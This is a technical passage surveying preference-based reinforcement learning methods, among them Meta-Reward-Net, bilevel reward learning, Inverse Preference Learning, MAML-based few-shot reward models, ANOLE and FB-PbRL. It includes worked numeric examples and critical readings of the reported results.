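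$$\nabla_\psi \mathcal{L}_Q = \frac{2\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\nabla_{\hat\theta}\mathcal{L}_Q \cdot \nabla_\theta Q_\theta(x_i)\big]\,\nabla_\psi r_\psi(x_i)$$

The bracket is a single number for each transition. If it is negative, a higher Q-value for $x_i$ would lower the preference loss, so the update raises the reward of $x_i$. If it is positive, the update lowers the reward.

For a single label, the bracket has a simple interpretation. Suppose the person preferred $\sigma^1$ and the copy gave that choice a probability of $p$. Then

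$$-\nabla_{\hat\theta}\mathcal{L}_Q = (1-p)\big[\nabla Q_{\hat\theta}(x^1) - \nabla Q_{\hat\theta}(x^2)\big]$$

A transition therefore gains reward if raising its Q-value in training raises the Q-value at the start of the preferred segment more than at the start of the rejected one. These tend to be transitions that the network represents similarly to the start of the preferred segment. The factor $1-p$ makes the correction large for choices that the Q-function predicts badly and close to zero for those it predicts well.

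The formula needs only first derivatives because the reward enters the trial update as an added term. Standard automatic differentiation software can compute it without special code.

### How far one trial update reaches

Suppose the Q-function and the reward model are both tables with a separate entry for every state-action pair, so changing one entry doesn't affect the others. Suppose also that a person prefers segment A, made up of the pairs $a_1, a_2, a_3$, to segment B, made up of $b_1, b_2, b_3$, and that the batch contains all six pairs.

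After the trial update, the copy's values are 10.0 for $a_1$ and 10.5 for $b_1$. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is $1/(1+e^{0.5}) \approx 0.378$, so $1-p \approx 0.622$. If $2\eta/n$ is 0.2 and the reward table's learning rate is 1, the reward of $a_1$ rises by $0.2 \times 0.622 \approx 0.124$ and the reward of $b_1$ falls by the same amount. The other four rewards don't change.

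The other rewards don't change because the prediction uses only the Q-values of $a_1$ and $b_1$. The reward of $a_2$ affects the copy's Q-value for $a_2$, but that value could influence $a_1$ only through the next-state term in its target, which the program holds fixed. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, by contrast, would raise all three rewards in A and lower all three in B by the same amount. If the batch had contained neither $a_1$ nor $b_1$, as would usually happen with hundreds of thousands of transitions in the buffer, the outer loss would have changed none of the rewards.

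Any wider effect therefore comes from how the networks generalise. A change of weights that raises the Q-value of $a_1$ also tends to raise the values of similar state-action pairs, which may include the next few moments of the same stride. One label can therefore adjust the rewards of many unlabelled transitions. But which pairs count as similar depends on the network, and may have little to do with which actions made the clip better. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't tell good actions from bad ones within a trajectory.

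Solving the lower-level problem completely would spread the correction differently, because the value of $a_1$ under a converged Q-function depends on every later reward that the current policy would collect. If the policy repeated segment A exactly, the rewards of $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ would have weights of 1, 0.99 and about 0.98 at a discount factor of 0.99. Rewards after the end of the segment would also count, so the correction would give credit to states that the person never saw.

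### A Q-value and a label measure different things

Liu and colleagues justify using first-pair Q-values by treating a Q-value as the expected return of the segment. But a Q-value covers the rest of the episode, and the person judged only a clip. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) uses 50-step segments and a discount factor of 0.99 on tasks of this kind. With those settings and a constant reward, the first 50 steps account for $1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 40\%$ of the Q-value, and the other 60% comes from steps after the clip.

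A Q-value also assumes that the agent follows its current policy after the first action, but the clip may show an older policy. Suppose two clips start in the same state with the same action, but the robot trips later in the second, so the person prefers the first. The Q-function gives both starts the same value, so it predicts a probability of 0.5 and the two gradients in the formula above cancel. The label then has no effect through the outer loss, although the reward model can still learn from it through the ordinary loss.

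The outer loss can penalize even an accurate Q-function. Suppose one clip earns a true reward of 0.6 per step and the other earns 0.5, so their 50-step totals are 30 and 25. The Bradley–Terry probability of preferring the first is then 0.993. But if the current policy would settle into the same gait within five steps from either clip's start, the correct Q-values differ by only about 0.49, which gives a probability of 0.62. The outer loss penalizes this lower probability and pushes the rewards near the two starts further apart than they should be.

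The mismatch matters less if the clips show steady behaviour from the current policy, because the steps after a good segment are then usually good too. Hu and colleagues found that PEBBLE's queries often don't meet this condition. The ordinary loss reduces the effect of the mismatch because it is computed on the same steps that the person judged.

### Results with few labels

Liu and colleagues tested Meta-Reward-Net on the nine tasks from the SURF paper, with a scripted teacher and ten runs per method. Both the label budget and the interval between corrections varied by task:

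| Task | Labels | Training steps between corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah, Button Press, Window Open | 100 | 5,000 |
| Four-legged robot | 700 | 3,000 |
| Drawer Open | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Door Open | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Sweep Into | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Hammer | 10,000 | 5,000 |

They report that Meta-Reward-Net clearly outperformed PEBBLE and SURF in both task suites, but did worse on the manipulation tasks than SAC trained on the true reward. SURF did almost exactly as well as PEBBLE on locomotion, although Park and colleagues had reported better results for SURF.

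To test how the number of labels affects Meta-Reward-Net's advantage, Liu and colleagues ran Walker and Door Open with 100, 400, 1,000 and 2,000 labels, five times each. Its lead was clearest with few labels, and the gaps between the three methods narrowed as the number rose. One would expect this, because the outer loss uses the same labels as the ordinary loss. Once there are enough labels for the ordinary loss to determine the reward well, using them again in the outer loss adds little.

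Liu and colleagues also tested whether the method achieves its stated purpose of making the Q-function more accurate. They compared each method's Q-values with the true ones on the same ten trajectories. The table gives the mean squared error and its standard deviation over ten runs.

| Method | Door Open | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| SAC on true reward | 0.45 ± 0.01 | 0.07 ± 0.02 |
| Meta-Reward-Net | 0.48 ± 0.06 | 0.10 ± 0.02 |
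| PEBBLE | 0.52 ± 0.05 | 0.12 ± 0.04 |
| SURF | 0.60 ± 0.32 | 0.11 ± 0.04 |

Meta-Reward-Net has the lowest error of the three preference-based methods on both tasks. On Door Open, it closes a little over half the gap between PEBBLE and SAC. But its lead over PEBBLE is about one and a half standard errors on each task, so chance could explain either result on its own. The evidence that Meta-Reward-Net performs tasks better is stronger than the evidence that more accurate Q-values are the reason.

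The method also adds a setting that PEBBLE doesn't have, the interval between corrections. Walker and Cheetah come from the same suite and have the same budget, but their intervals differ by a factor of five. On a new task, someone would have to guess the interval or try several, and comparing the results properly would require either the true reward or more human judgments.

Another group's results also suggest that the method is less dependable than the original curves imply. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used *Meta-Reward-Net* as a baseline and found that its performance varied widely between runs. One average score of 48 had a 95% confidence interval of ±38. Another average score rose from 151 with the labels alone to 644 when data from poor behaviour was added.

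Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the human feedback, and that learning from images would need larger networks and more data. Wrong labels are a particular concern because each one enters both losses. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) explain in *RIME* that, in methods built on PEBBLE, noisy labels bias the reward model, whose rewards distort the Q-function, which then misdirects the policy. Meta-Reward-Net would also evaluate the Q-function against the wrong labels.

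### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove that the smallest expected squared gradient of the outer loss over $T$ corrections is at most of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, and that the gradient of the critic loss tends to zero as training continues. Both theorems assume smooth losses, bounded gradients and particular learning-rate schedules.

A small gradient means that further small steps would change little, but the loss may still be high, since the gradient also vanishes at a poor local minimum or on a plateau. The first theorem applies only to the best of the $T$ corrections, which may not be the last. Neither theorem covers how well the policy performs or how many labels it needs, because $T$ counts updates and the set of labels could be any size.

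Another weakness of the first theorem is that it requires the trial update's learning rate $\eta$ to shrink in proportion to $1/T$. Since $\eta$ multiplies the whole gradient in the chain-rule formula, a longer run makes the gradient small by making the trial update small, as long as the other factors stay bounded. This happens whether or not the Q-function predicts the labels any better. The theorem is therefore weak support for the method, and most of the evidence for it has to come from the experiments.

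The gradient that a program estimates from small batches also differs from the one in the theory. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, studied a related family of algorithms that also take gradients through an inner update. They found that the two-level structure itself biases the estimate, by an amount that depends on the inner learning rate, the number of inner steps, the sample size and the noise.

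### Later bilevel methods

Meta-Reward-Net puts the Q-function at the lower level of its bilevel optimization, while later work mostly puts the policy there. *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* (2024) gives the usual form, in which the lower level finds the best policy for a given reward and the upper level adjusts the reward until its predicted preferences match the labels.

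Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, showed why this changes the gradient. When the reward changes, the policy changes, and so do the clips that the person will see next. PEBBLE and SURF fit the reward to the clips already collected and ignore this effect. Meta-Reward-Net ignores it too, since its outer loss uses a fixed set of labelled pairs. PARL includes it, which requires knowing how the best policy parameters $\theta^*$ respond to a change in the reward. With $J$ now standing for the policy's expected return, calculus gives the answer:

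$$\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial \psi} = -\big[\nabla^2_{\theta\theta} J\big]^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\theta\psi} J$$

The first factor is the inverse of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives for every pair of policy parameters. Chakraborty and colleagues report that their method cut the samples needed to solve tasks from the Control Suite and Meta-World by up to 63%. But the Hessian grows with the square of the number of parameters. Saxena and colleagues calculate that for their networks of about 2.6 million parameters each, it would have around 7 trillion entries, far too many to store on their graphics card. The formula also assumes that each reward has a single best policy.

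*On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trains two policies so that it needs only first derivatives, not the Hessian. One policy maximises the learned reward, and the other maximises that reward minus a small multiple of the preference loss. The reward update combines the ordinary preference gradient with a term that raises rewards where the second policy goes and lowers them where the first goes.

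They also derived a *sample complexity*, a bound on how many samples the algorithm needs to reach a given accuracy. The algorithm takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-3}$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, to bring the average squared gradient below a tolerance $\epsilon$, apart from an error due to imperfect Q-values. Saxena and colleagues lowered this bound to $\epsilon^{-2}$ in July 2026, so making the tolerance ten times smaller multiplies the bound by 100 instead of 1,000.

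The improvement comes from a known property of the entropy-regularised objective, which SAC also uses. Under that objective, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\tau)$, where the temperature $\tau$ controls randomness. If an algorithm knows how the Q-values change with the reward, it can therefore calculate how the policy changes. It can learn the change in Q-values in much the same way as it learns a Q-function. The result is exact only if the policy network can represent the best policy. Otherwise, some error remains however many samples the algorithm collects.

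Both bounds count states, actions and trajectories sampled from the environment, not the questions a person must answer. Both proofs also assume that the preference gradient for the current policy can be estimated reliably at every reward update. Taken literally, this would require new labels each time, but the experiments use a small, fixed number of labels in total. The proofs also rely on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which a small gradient guarantees a nearly optimal result. Gaur and colleagues assume it for a combination of the policy and preference objectives, and Saxena and colleagues assume it for the policy objective alone. Either version is hard to verify for a neural network.

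Gaur and colleagues compared their approach with PEBBLE on Walker with 100 labels and Door Open with 1,000, the same budgets that Liu and colleagues had used, and reported better learning on both. However, they tested only a simplified objective, which drops one term from the algorithm they had analysed, and left the full version to future work. The simplification relies on rewards never being negative, but reward networks in PEBBLE and methods based on it usually produce values between −1 and 1.

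Saxena and colleagues tested their algorithm on Walker walking and Cheetah running, with 500 labels and five runs per task. It got higher returns than the method of Gaur and colleagues on both tasks. The comparison didn't include PEBBLE or Meta-Reward-Net, so it can't show whether the more exact gradient is better than a single trial update. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same general approach to fine-tuning language models.

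### Dropping the reward network

If the reward model and the Q-function have to agree with the same labels, one of them may be unnecessary. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, remove the reward network and train the Q-function on the preferences directly. For a fixed policy, each reward function has exactly one Q-function and each Q-function implies exactly one reward function. Rearranging the equation that defines Q-values recovers the reward:

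$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big]$$

If an action has a Q-value of 10.0 and leads to a state with a value of 9.6, its implied reward at a discount factor of 0.99 is $10.0 - 0.99 \times 9.6 \approx 0.50$.

Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) adds up these implied rewards over each segment and puts the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. This avoids the mismatch in Meta-Reward-Net. Subtracting the value of the next state removes later rewards from each step's Q-value, so the totals cover exactly the steps the person judged. Every step of the segment also enters the loss, not just the first.

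Training alternates between fitting the Q-function to the labels and improving the state values $V$ with an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. In the main experiments, the program works from a fixed dataset and extracts the policy at the end.

Training the Q-function also requires a penalty on large implied rewards. The labels can't rule out a constant added to every reward, and at a discount factor of 0.99, adding a constant to every reward raises every Q-value by 100 times that constant. Without the penalty, the implied rewards can keep rising, which raises the Q-values too. When Hejna and Sadigh removed it, the average score fell from 74 to 10 on one dataset for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and from 60 to 5 on one for a two-legged walker.

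They compared IPL with a conventional reward model on eight datasets with real human labels, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm for both. They count IPL as equal or better on six of the eight. But the conventional model had the higher average on six, mostly by small margins, and averaged 84 overall against 79 for IPL. IPL's results varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 against 8.2. IPL also used about 279,000 parameters, compared with 348,000 for the conventional method and 2.9 million for Preference Transformer, a larger reward model. IPL beat Preference Transformer on five datasets.

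Hejna and Sadigh varied the number of labels on five Meta-World tasks with scripted answers. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | Reward model, 500 labels | IPL, 500 labels | Reward model, 4,000 labels | IPL, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press | 66.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 | 90.2 |
| Drawer Open | 65.9 | 62.1 | 94.6 | 96.6 |
| Sweep Into | 33.0 | 34.5 | 70.8 | 65.9 |
| Plate Slide | 54.6 | 52.9 | 55.2 | 54.9 |
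| Assembly | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 |

With 500 labels, IPL did no better than the reward model on most tasks and worse on Button Press. Its advantage there appeared only with more labels, the opposite of the pattern for Meta-Reward-Net. Removing the reward network makes the system smaller and leaves fewer settings to tune, but these results give no evidence that it reduces the number of labels people must provide.

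The saving in size matters more for language models, whose reward models can be very large. Hejna and Sadigh show that when each episode is a single decision, IPL reduces to direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues developed at the same time for language models.

Combining the two networks makes training less stable. The implied reward keeps changing along with the policy, and on some datasets performance peaked early and then declined. With early stopping, IPL would also have beaten Preference Transformer on a sixth dataset. However, choosing when to stop requires measuring true performance, which is easy in a simulator but often expensive on a real task.

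## Pretraining a reward model on earlier tasks

PEBBLE and the methods built on it start every task with an untrained reward model. The first labels therefore teach it things that hardly change between tasks, such as that a robot arm should reach for the object. If the arm has already learned to open windows and drawers, the reward model could learn these things in advance from the data for those tasks. The person would then only have to convey what is new.

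Hejna and Sadigh (2022) developed this idea in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, a year before Inverse Preference Learning. Their method trains a reward model on labelled pairs from *source tasks*, then adapts it to a new *target task* with a small number of answers. The source labels don't have to come from people. If the source tasks have reward functions, a scripted teacher can label as many pairs as the program needs. If the source tasks have only trained policies, the program can assume that a clip from the policy trained on a given task shows better performance on that task than a clip from any other policy.

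### Training a model to adapt quickly

Fitting one reward model to the labels from all the source tasks fails when the tasks conflict. Opening a door and closing it reward opposite movements, so a model fitted to both learns a reward that, on average, doesn't depend on the door's movement.

*Meta-learning* trains a model to adapt well. Hejna and Sadigh chose model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a general method from 2017. It searches for starting weights that give good predictions on any one task after a few gradient steps on a little data from that task.

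For each source task $i$, the program takes two batches of labelled pairs, a support set $D_i^s$ to adapt on and a held-out set $D_i^h$ to test on. The *inner update* adapts the shared starting weights $\psi$ to the task:

$$\psi_i = \psi - \eta\, \nabla_\psi \mathcal{L}(\psi, D_i^s)$$

The *outer update* then changes the starting weights so that the adapted weights do better on the held-out pairs:

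$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta\, \nabla_\psi \sum_i \mathcal{L}(\psi_i, D_i^h)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and $\eta$ and $\beta$ are learning rates. As in Meta-Reward-Net, the outer gradient passes through the inner update. Hejna and Sadigh used 32 pairs in each set and four source tasks at a time. They trained the inner learning rates along with the weights.

A model with two weights, $w$ and $u$, illustrates what this achieves. Suppose it scores a segment as $w \cdot u \cdot x$, where $x$ is how far the door opens. Of two segments, the one with $x = 1$ is better for the task of opening the door, and the one with $x = 0$ is better for closing it. The model starts at $w = 0$ and $u = 1$, and both learning rates are 1.

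At the start, the model gives each segment a probability of 0.5 on both tasks. Joint training would change nothing, because the two tasks pull $w$ equally hard in opposite directions and the gradient for $u$ is zero when $w$ is zero. MAML does make progress:

1. In the inner update for opening, $w$ rises from 0 to 0.5 and $u$ stays at 1. The preferred segment now scores 0.5 more than the other, which gives it a probability of 0.622.
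2. In the inner update for closing, $w$ falls to −0.5. The preferred segment again gets a probability of 0.622.
3. In the outer update, the two tasks cancel out for $w$ but not for $u$, since a larger $u$ would have made both adaptations more effective. Each task contributes 0.378, so $u$ rises to about 1.755.

From the new starting point, one label moves $w$ by 0.878 and raises the probability of the preferred segment to about 0.82. The starting weights still favour neither opening nor closing the door, but the model now responds much more strongly to evidence about it.

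### Starting again after every round of answers

On the target task, few-shot preference learning follows the PEBBLE loop with one important change:

1. Every 5,000 steps on Meta-World, the program collects 8 to 20 answers. It picks the first pairs at random and later ones by disagreement sampling.
2. It returns the reward models to their pretrained weights, discarding the previous adaptation.
3. It adapts them again on all the labels collected so far. This takes up to 40 inner steps and stops when the model predicts 95% of the labels correctly. If 40 steps aren't enough, a standard optimiser called Adam continues the training.
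4. SAC trains on the relabelled buffer, as in PEBBLE.

The reset is necessary because MAML prepared only the pretrained weights for fast adaptation. The weights after the first session lack that preparation, and they have been fitted to labels about the agent's earliest and clumsiest behaviour. Starting again from the pretrained weights lets early and late labels shape the reward together, and it takes no human time.

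To test this, Hejna and Sadigh ran a baseline named Init, which starts from the pretrained weights and updates them with Adam, as PEBBLE does, without ever resetting them. Init generally did better than PEBBLE on Meta-World but worse than the full method, so a good starting point accounts for only part of the gain. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reset, because Init also omits the inner steps with their learned learning rates.

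### One twentieth of the labels

The main experiment used ten Meta-World source tasks, each in 25 variations with different object positions. For each variation, Hejna and Sadigh recorded episodes from scripted expert policies with some noise added, episodes from experts for other variations and tasks, and a few random episodes. They sampled 6,000 pairs per variation and labelled them using the true reward. This mixture matters because McKinney and colleagues had suspected that a reward model trained only on labels of good behaviour could not train a new agent.

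They tested the method on six tasks outside the source set, using about one twentieth of PEBBLE's original label budgets. A scripted teacher gave 200 labels each for Window Close and Door Close, 500 each for Door Unlock and Button Press, 1,000 for Drawer Open and 2,500 for Sweep Into. Over five runs, the method reached nearly 100% success on almost every task. It matched SAC trained on the true reward on every task except Button Press. PEBBLE learned no useful policy with the same budgets. On Window Close, Door Unlock and Sweep Into, the method did nearly as well with half as many labels.

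Hejna and Sadigh also reran PEBBLE with 20 times as many labels and found that it performed about as well as their method. Both used 25-step segments, so longer clips don't explain the difference in the number of labels. But they tested PEBBLE only at the full budget and at one twentieth of it. If PEBBLE would also have succeeded with a quarter of the full budget, the saving is smaller than twentyfold. They didn't compare their method with SURF, which had solved the related Window Open task with 400 labels and no source tasks.

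The method also worked for locomotion. After pretraining on ten running speeds, it learned to make a Cheetah run at an unseen speed of 1.5 metres per second from about 100 labels. PEBBLE performed much worse, even with 1,000 labels. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Hejna and Sadigh left out PEBBLE's exploration stage, which they acknowledge helps on locomotion tasks.

### What happened with real people

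Feedback budgets this small make it practical for a person to give the feedback. One expert user, who knew the method and the benchmarks, trained two policies with each method on each of four tasks. The four policies for each task trained in parallel on one computer, and the times below include waiting for the agents to train.

| Task | Queries per policy | Time until all four policies had their answers |
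|---|---|---|
| Point Mass: move a dot to a hidden goal | 36 | 22 minutes |
| Reacher: move a jointed arm to a hidden goal | 48 | 28 minutes |
| Window Close | 64 | 45 minutes |
| Door Close | 100 | About an hour |

Hejna and Sadigh first had to change the procedure because disagreement sampling often chose pairs of clips that looked identical to a person, differing only slightly in the positions of the robot's joints. People could only guess which clip was better, although a scripted teacher could still rank them. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let users skip queries, with skipped queries still counting against the budget, and chose half of the Meta-World queries at random. They also let the agent train for longer between sessions.

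On Point Mass and Reacher, the pretrained method earned more of the true reward than PEBBLE did. On Window Close, PEBBLE failed completely. On both Meta-World tasks, the user skipped fewer pairs and gave fewer wrong answers, judged by the hidden reward, when training the pretrained method. This is probably because pretraining sends the arm towards the object early on, so the clips differ in ways a person can see. Near the end of Window Close, one of the pretrained method's queries showed a closed window and an open one, while PEBBLE's query at the same point showed two similar arm positions. These results suggest that pretraining can reduce the number of wasted answers as well as the number of answers needed, but they come from only two policies per method and one expert user.

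Four users, all familiar with robot learning, gave 48 answers per policy on Reacher. The pretrained method beat PEBBLE for all four. Its performance began to fall only when a user's answers agreed with the hidden reward less than 75% of the time.

### When the source tasks mislead the model

Pretraining worked less well on Door Close with human answers. The easiest solution is to slam the arm into the door, and PEBBLE, which had no earlier tasks to draw on, made real progress this way. The pretrained reward model had learned to favour grasping objects first, so it rewarded the robot for grasping the handle and then closing the door. Hejna and Sadigh acknowledge that pretraining held the model back here. The same method had solved Door Close in the scripted experiment, which used 200 labels instead of 100, so more labels can apparently overcome a misleading start.

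More generally, Hejna and Sadigh expect a reward model trained from scratch to do better than an adapted one if the target task is very different from the source tasks. They didn't test how different it has to be. Someone would have to judge how similar the tasks are before collecting any labels, and Door Close shows how hard that is, since tasks with windows and drawers look like good preparation for closing a door.

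They also tried the method on a real Franka Panda robot arm, with tasks that involved moving the arm or pushing a block to a hidden location. They trained the reward models and policies entirely in simulation with scripted labels, then ran the finished policies on the robot. The table gives the final distance from the goal in centimetres.

| Task | Few-shot | PEBBLE | Distance that counts as success |
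|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, first goal | 6.1 ± 4.1 | 10.5 ± 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Reach, second goal | 5.6 ± 0.9 | 12.9 ± 6.7 | 2.5 |
| Push, first goal | 18.8 ± 17.5 | 28.0 ± 6.5 | 5 |
| Push, second goal | 5.6 ± 3.5 | 17.3 ± 9.7 | 5 |

The pretrained method ended closer to the goal every time, but its average distance was outside the success threshold for all four goals. The experiment is therefore better evidence for choosing the pretrained method over the other than for using either one.

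### ANOLE: choosing among known tasks with ten questions

Few-shot preference learning adapts a whole reward network and then trains a new policy on it, which takes many more environment steps. *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces ANOLE, a method that pretrains the policy as well. The policy, the Q-function and a network that predicts preferences all receive an extra input $z$, a list of five numbers that describes the task. During pretraining, the program learns these networks together with suitable values of $z$ for each source task. On a new task, the program keeps the networks fixed and only searches for a good $z$, so the policy needs no further training.

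Finding $z$ is like playing the Rényi–Ulam game, a version of twenty questions in which some answers are false. The program draws candidate values of $z$ from those it learned on the source tasks. Each candidate predicts which of two clips the person will prefer, so each answer is evidence for some candidates and against others.

If every answer were correct, the best strategy would be a binary search, which asks about a pair that splits the pool in half and discards the half that predicted wrongly. But then a single mistaken answer would eliminate the right candidate for good. ANOLE instead allows for up to $E$ mistakes. With $n$ questions left and $e(z)$ wrong predictions by candidate $z$ so far, it gives the candidate a weight known as *Berlekamp's volume*:

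$$\text{vol}(z) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{E-e(z)} \binom{n}{\ell}$$

This is the number of ways the remaining answers could contain mistakes and still leave $z$ within the limit. The total over all candidates measures the remaining uncertainty. The program looks at 100 random pairs of clips from the buffer and asks about the pair that guarantees the largest reduction in that total, whichever way the person answers.

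Ren and colleagues used ten questions and allowed two mistakes, so each candidate starts with a weight of $1 + 10 + 45 = 56$. Their rule for the size of the pool, $2^{10}/56$ rounded down, gives 18 candidates and a total weight of 1,008. After the first answer, a candidate that predicted it correctly has a weight of $1 + 9 + 36 = 46$, and one that predicted it wrongly has $1 + 9 = 10$. A pair that splits the candidates nine to nine leaves 504, half the total, after either answer. A pair that splits them twelve to six could leave 612, so the program chooses the even split. After ten answers, it picks the candidate with the fewest wrong predictions.

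The experiments with ANOLE used six simulated locomotion benchmarks, in which tasks differ in the direction, speed or location the robot should aim for. A scripted teacher answered ten questions and gave the wrong answer 20% of the time. ANOLE did better than binary search, random questions and two versions of an earlier method that used a neural network to infer $z$ from the answers. Even random questions beat that earlier method, so much of the benefit came from testing a pool of candidates directly.

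When the teacher made no mistakes, binary search did as well as ANOLE. The two also performed about equally when mistakes were likely only on close comparisons, because the program usually chose pairs with a clear winner. Berlekamp's volume therefore protects mainly against careless errors, though it can't remove their effect entirely. At an error rate of 20%, the chance of more than two mistakes in ten answers is about 32%.

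People did better than that. In trials on three of the benchmarks, with 200 answers for each, the human error rate was 6.2%, which puts the chance of more than two mistakes at about 2%, so the robot performed better than it had with the scripted teacher. The task was easy, though. Instead of expressing their own preferences, participants saw the robot's paths as flat plots next to an arrow for the assigned direction and judged which path followed it better.

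Ten answers are enough because the program only has to choose among about 18 possibilities. However, ANOLE can't learn behaviour outside the range of its source tasks. Ren and colleagues drew candidates from that range to avoid unpredictable results from the policy. The method also assumes that only the goal changes between tasks. If the robot or its surroundings behave differently, the pretrained policy can't adapt.

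### Pretraining without any tasks

Few-shot preference learning and ANOLE both need source tasks with known rewards or labels. FB-PbRL, the method in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, instead pretrains on recordings of a robot exploring its environment, with no rewards or preferences attached.

From these recordings, FB-PbRL learns two networks. The backward network $B(s)$ turns a state into a list of numbers, typically a few hundred. The forward network $F(s,a,z)$ in effect predicts the discounted sum of those lists over the states that will follow action $a$, if the agent then pursues the goal described by $z$. If the reward for a task is a weighted sum of the numbers in $B(s)$, with the weights given by $z$, then the Q-function needs no further training:

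$$r(s) = z^\top B(s) \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z)^\top z$$

Learning a new task then means finding $z$. With $\bar B(\sigma)$ as the average of $B$ over a segment, and up to a constant scale, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\big(z^\top \bar B(\sigma^1)\big)}{\exp\big(z^\top \bar B(\sigma^1)\big) + \exp\big(z^\top \bar B(\sigma^2)\big)}$$

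This is ordinary logistic regression, so its loss is guaranteed to have no poor local minima, unlike the loss for training a reward network. The full method then fine-tunes $F$, $B$ and the policy for the task while continuing to search for $z$.

The main experiments used 2,000 scripted labels and a fixed dataset for each robot, with no new interaction. The table gives the average return over four tasks per robot, next to the best of five other methods that learn from preferences on fixed data.

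| Robot | Best other method | FB-PbRL, searching for $z$ only | FB-PbRL with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Four-legged robot | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Point Mass | 338 | 69 | 571 |

On the four-legged robot, cutting the number of labels from 2,000 to 200 reduced performance by only about 10%. With 20% of the labels reversed, the method still did better than all the others.

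The Point Mass results show the limits of general-purpose pretraining. Without fine-tuning, the method performed far worse than the best alternative. Even with fine-tuning, the return for the goal in the bottom right corner was only 6, because the exploration data rarely reached that corner and the labels provided little information about it. Collecting more preferences on the same recordings would probably not help much.

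The advantage was also smaller on datasets with human labels. On two datasets in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen, FB-PbRL scored 70 against 76 for a competing method on the first and 89 against 75 on the second. The paper suggests that the first dataset was too small for good pretraining. On a button-pressing task in Meta-World, FB-PbRL succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 70% for the best alternative.

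### Inferring the task from labelled examples

A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) apply the same mechanism to control. They pretrain a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on many tasks. On a new task, it receives the current state and a *context* of labelled behaviour, and outputs an action without any adjustment to its weights or to a task vector such as $z$.

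The method has two versions. In the first, a label compares two actions in the same state, and training makes the transformer more likely to choose the preferred action, given the other labels in the context. In the second, a label compares two whole trajectories. One transformer learns to estimate the reward of each step from such comparisons, and another learns to choose actions given trajectories that include these estimated rewards.

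Both versions need at most three trajectories from the new task, but the number of answers they need can differ greatly. When labels compare trajectories, the context holds two trajectories with one label between them and a third with no label, so a single answer is enough. When labels compare actions, every step has its own label, so a 150-step trajectory has 150 labels.

Dong and colleagues used two environments, DarkRoom and Reach, and generated all the labels from hidden rewards. DarkRoom is a 10-by-10 grid with an unknown goal square. They pretrained on 80 goals and tested on 20 others. Reach is a Meta-World task in which a robot arm moves to a point in space. They used 45 goals for pretraining and five for testing. For the trajectory version, they generated 5,000 labelled pairs per source task.

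In DarkRoom, the version with action labels matched a transformer given true rewards and optimal actions when the context showed good behaviour, but did worse than it when the context was poorer. On Reach, the version with action labels consistently beat that transformer. The trajectory version did less well, as expected from so little feedback. It still improved on the behaviour in its context when that behaviour was of low or medium quality, and it beat SAC trained from scratch for 1,000 episodes.

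The Reach results are weaker evidence than they seem. According to the environment's description, the agent observes the target position, so a policy could in principle go straight to the target without using the preferences. DarkRoom hides the goal, so it better tests whether the transformer infers the task from labels. In both environments, the tasks differ only in the goal's location, a much narrower range than the window, door and drawer tasks in few-shot preference learning.

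### Treating each user as a task

For a language model, the new "task" may be a new person. People disagree about which of two answers is better, and no single user will label thousands of pairs. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, apply MAML to this problem in a method they call Meta Reward Modeling. The reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ for user $i$ is a weighted sum of base reward functions that all users share:

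$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}\, \phi_k(x,y)$$

During pretraining, the method learns the base functions $\phi_k$ and a common starting point for the weights. For a new user, it changes only the weights, taking one or a few gradient steps on that user's labels. Cai and colleagues used two base functions, so users' reward models differ in only two numbers. They found little benefit from using more base functions in their experiments.

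Plain MAML minimises the total loss over all tasks, which can favour the majority over people with unusual tastes. Cai and colleagues therefore give users with a high loss after adaptation more influence on the outer update. This influence rises gradually with the loss, because training only on the users with the highest loss made the results worse.

They tested the method on two datasets, keeping half of the users out of pretraining to serve as new users. In PRISM, which contains conversations with language models, each new user supplied about three conversations for adaptation. In a Reddit dataset of paired summaries, each supplied 50 labelled pairs. The table shows the percentage of the new users' other choices that each reward model predicted correctly. The Reddit results are for pretraining with 100 pairs per user.

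| Reward model | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model for everyone | 64.2 | 67.8 |
| Best other personalised method | 64.5 | 68.6 |
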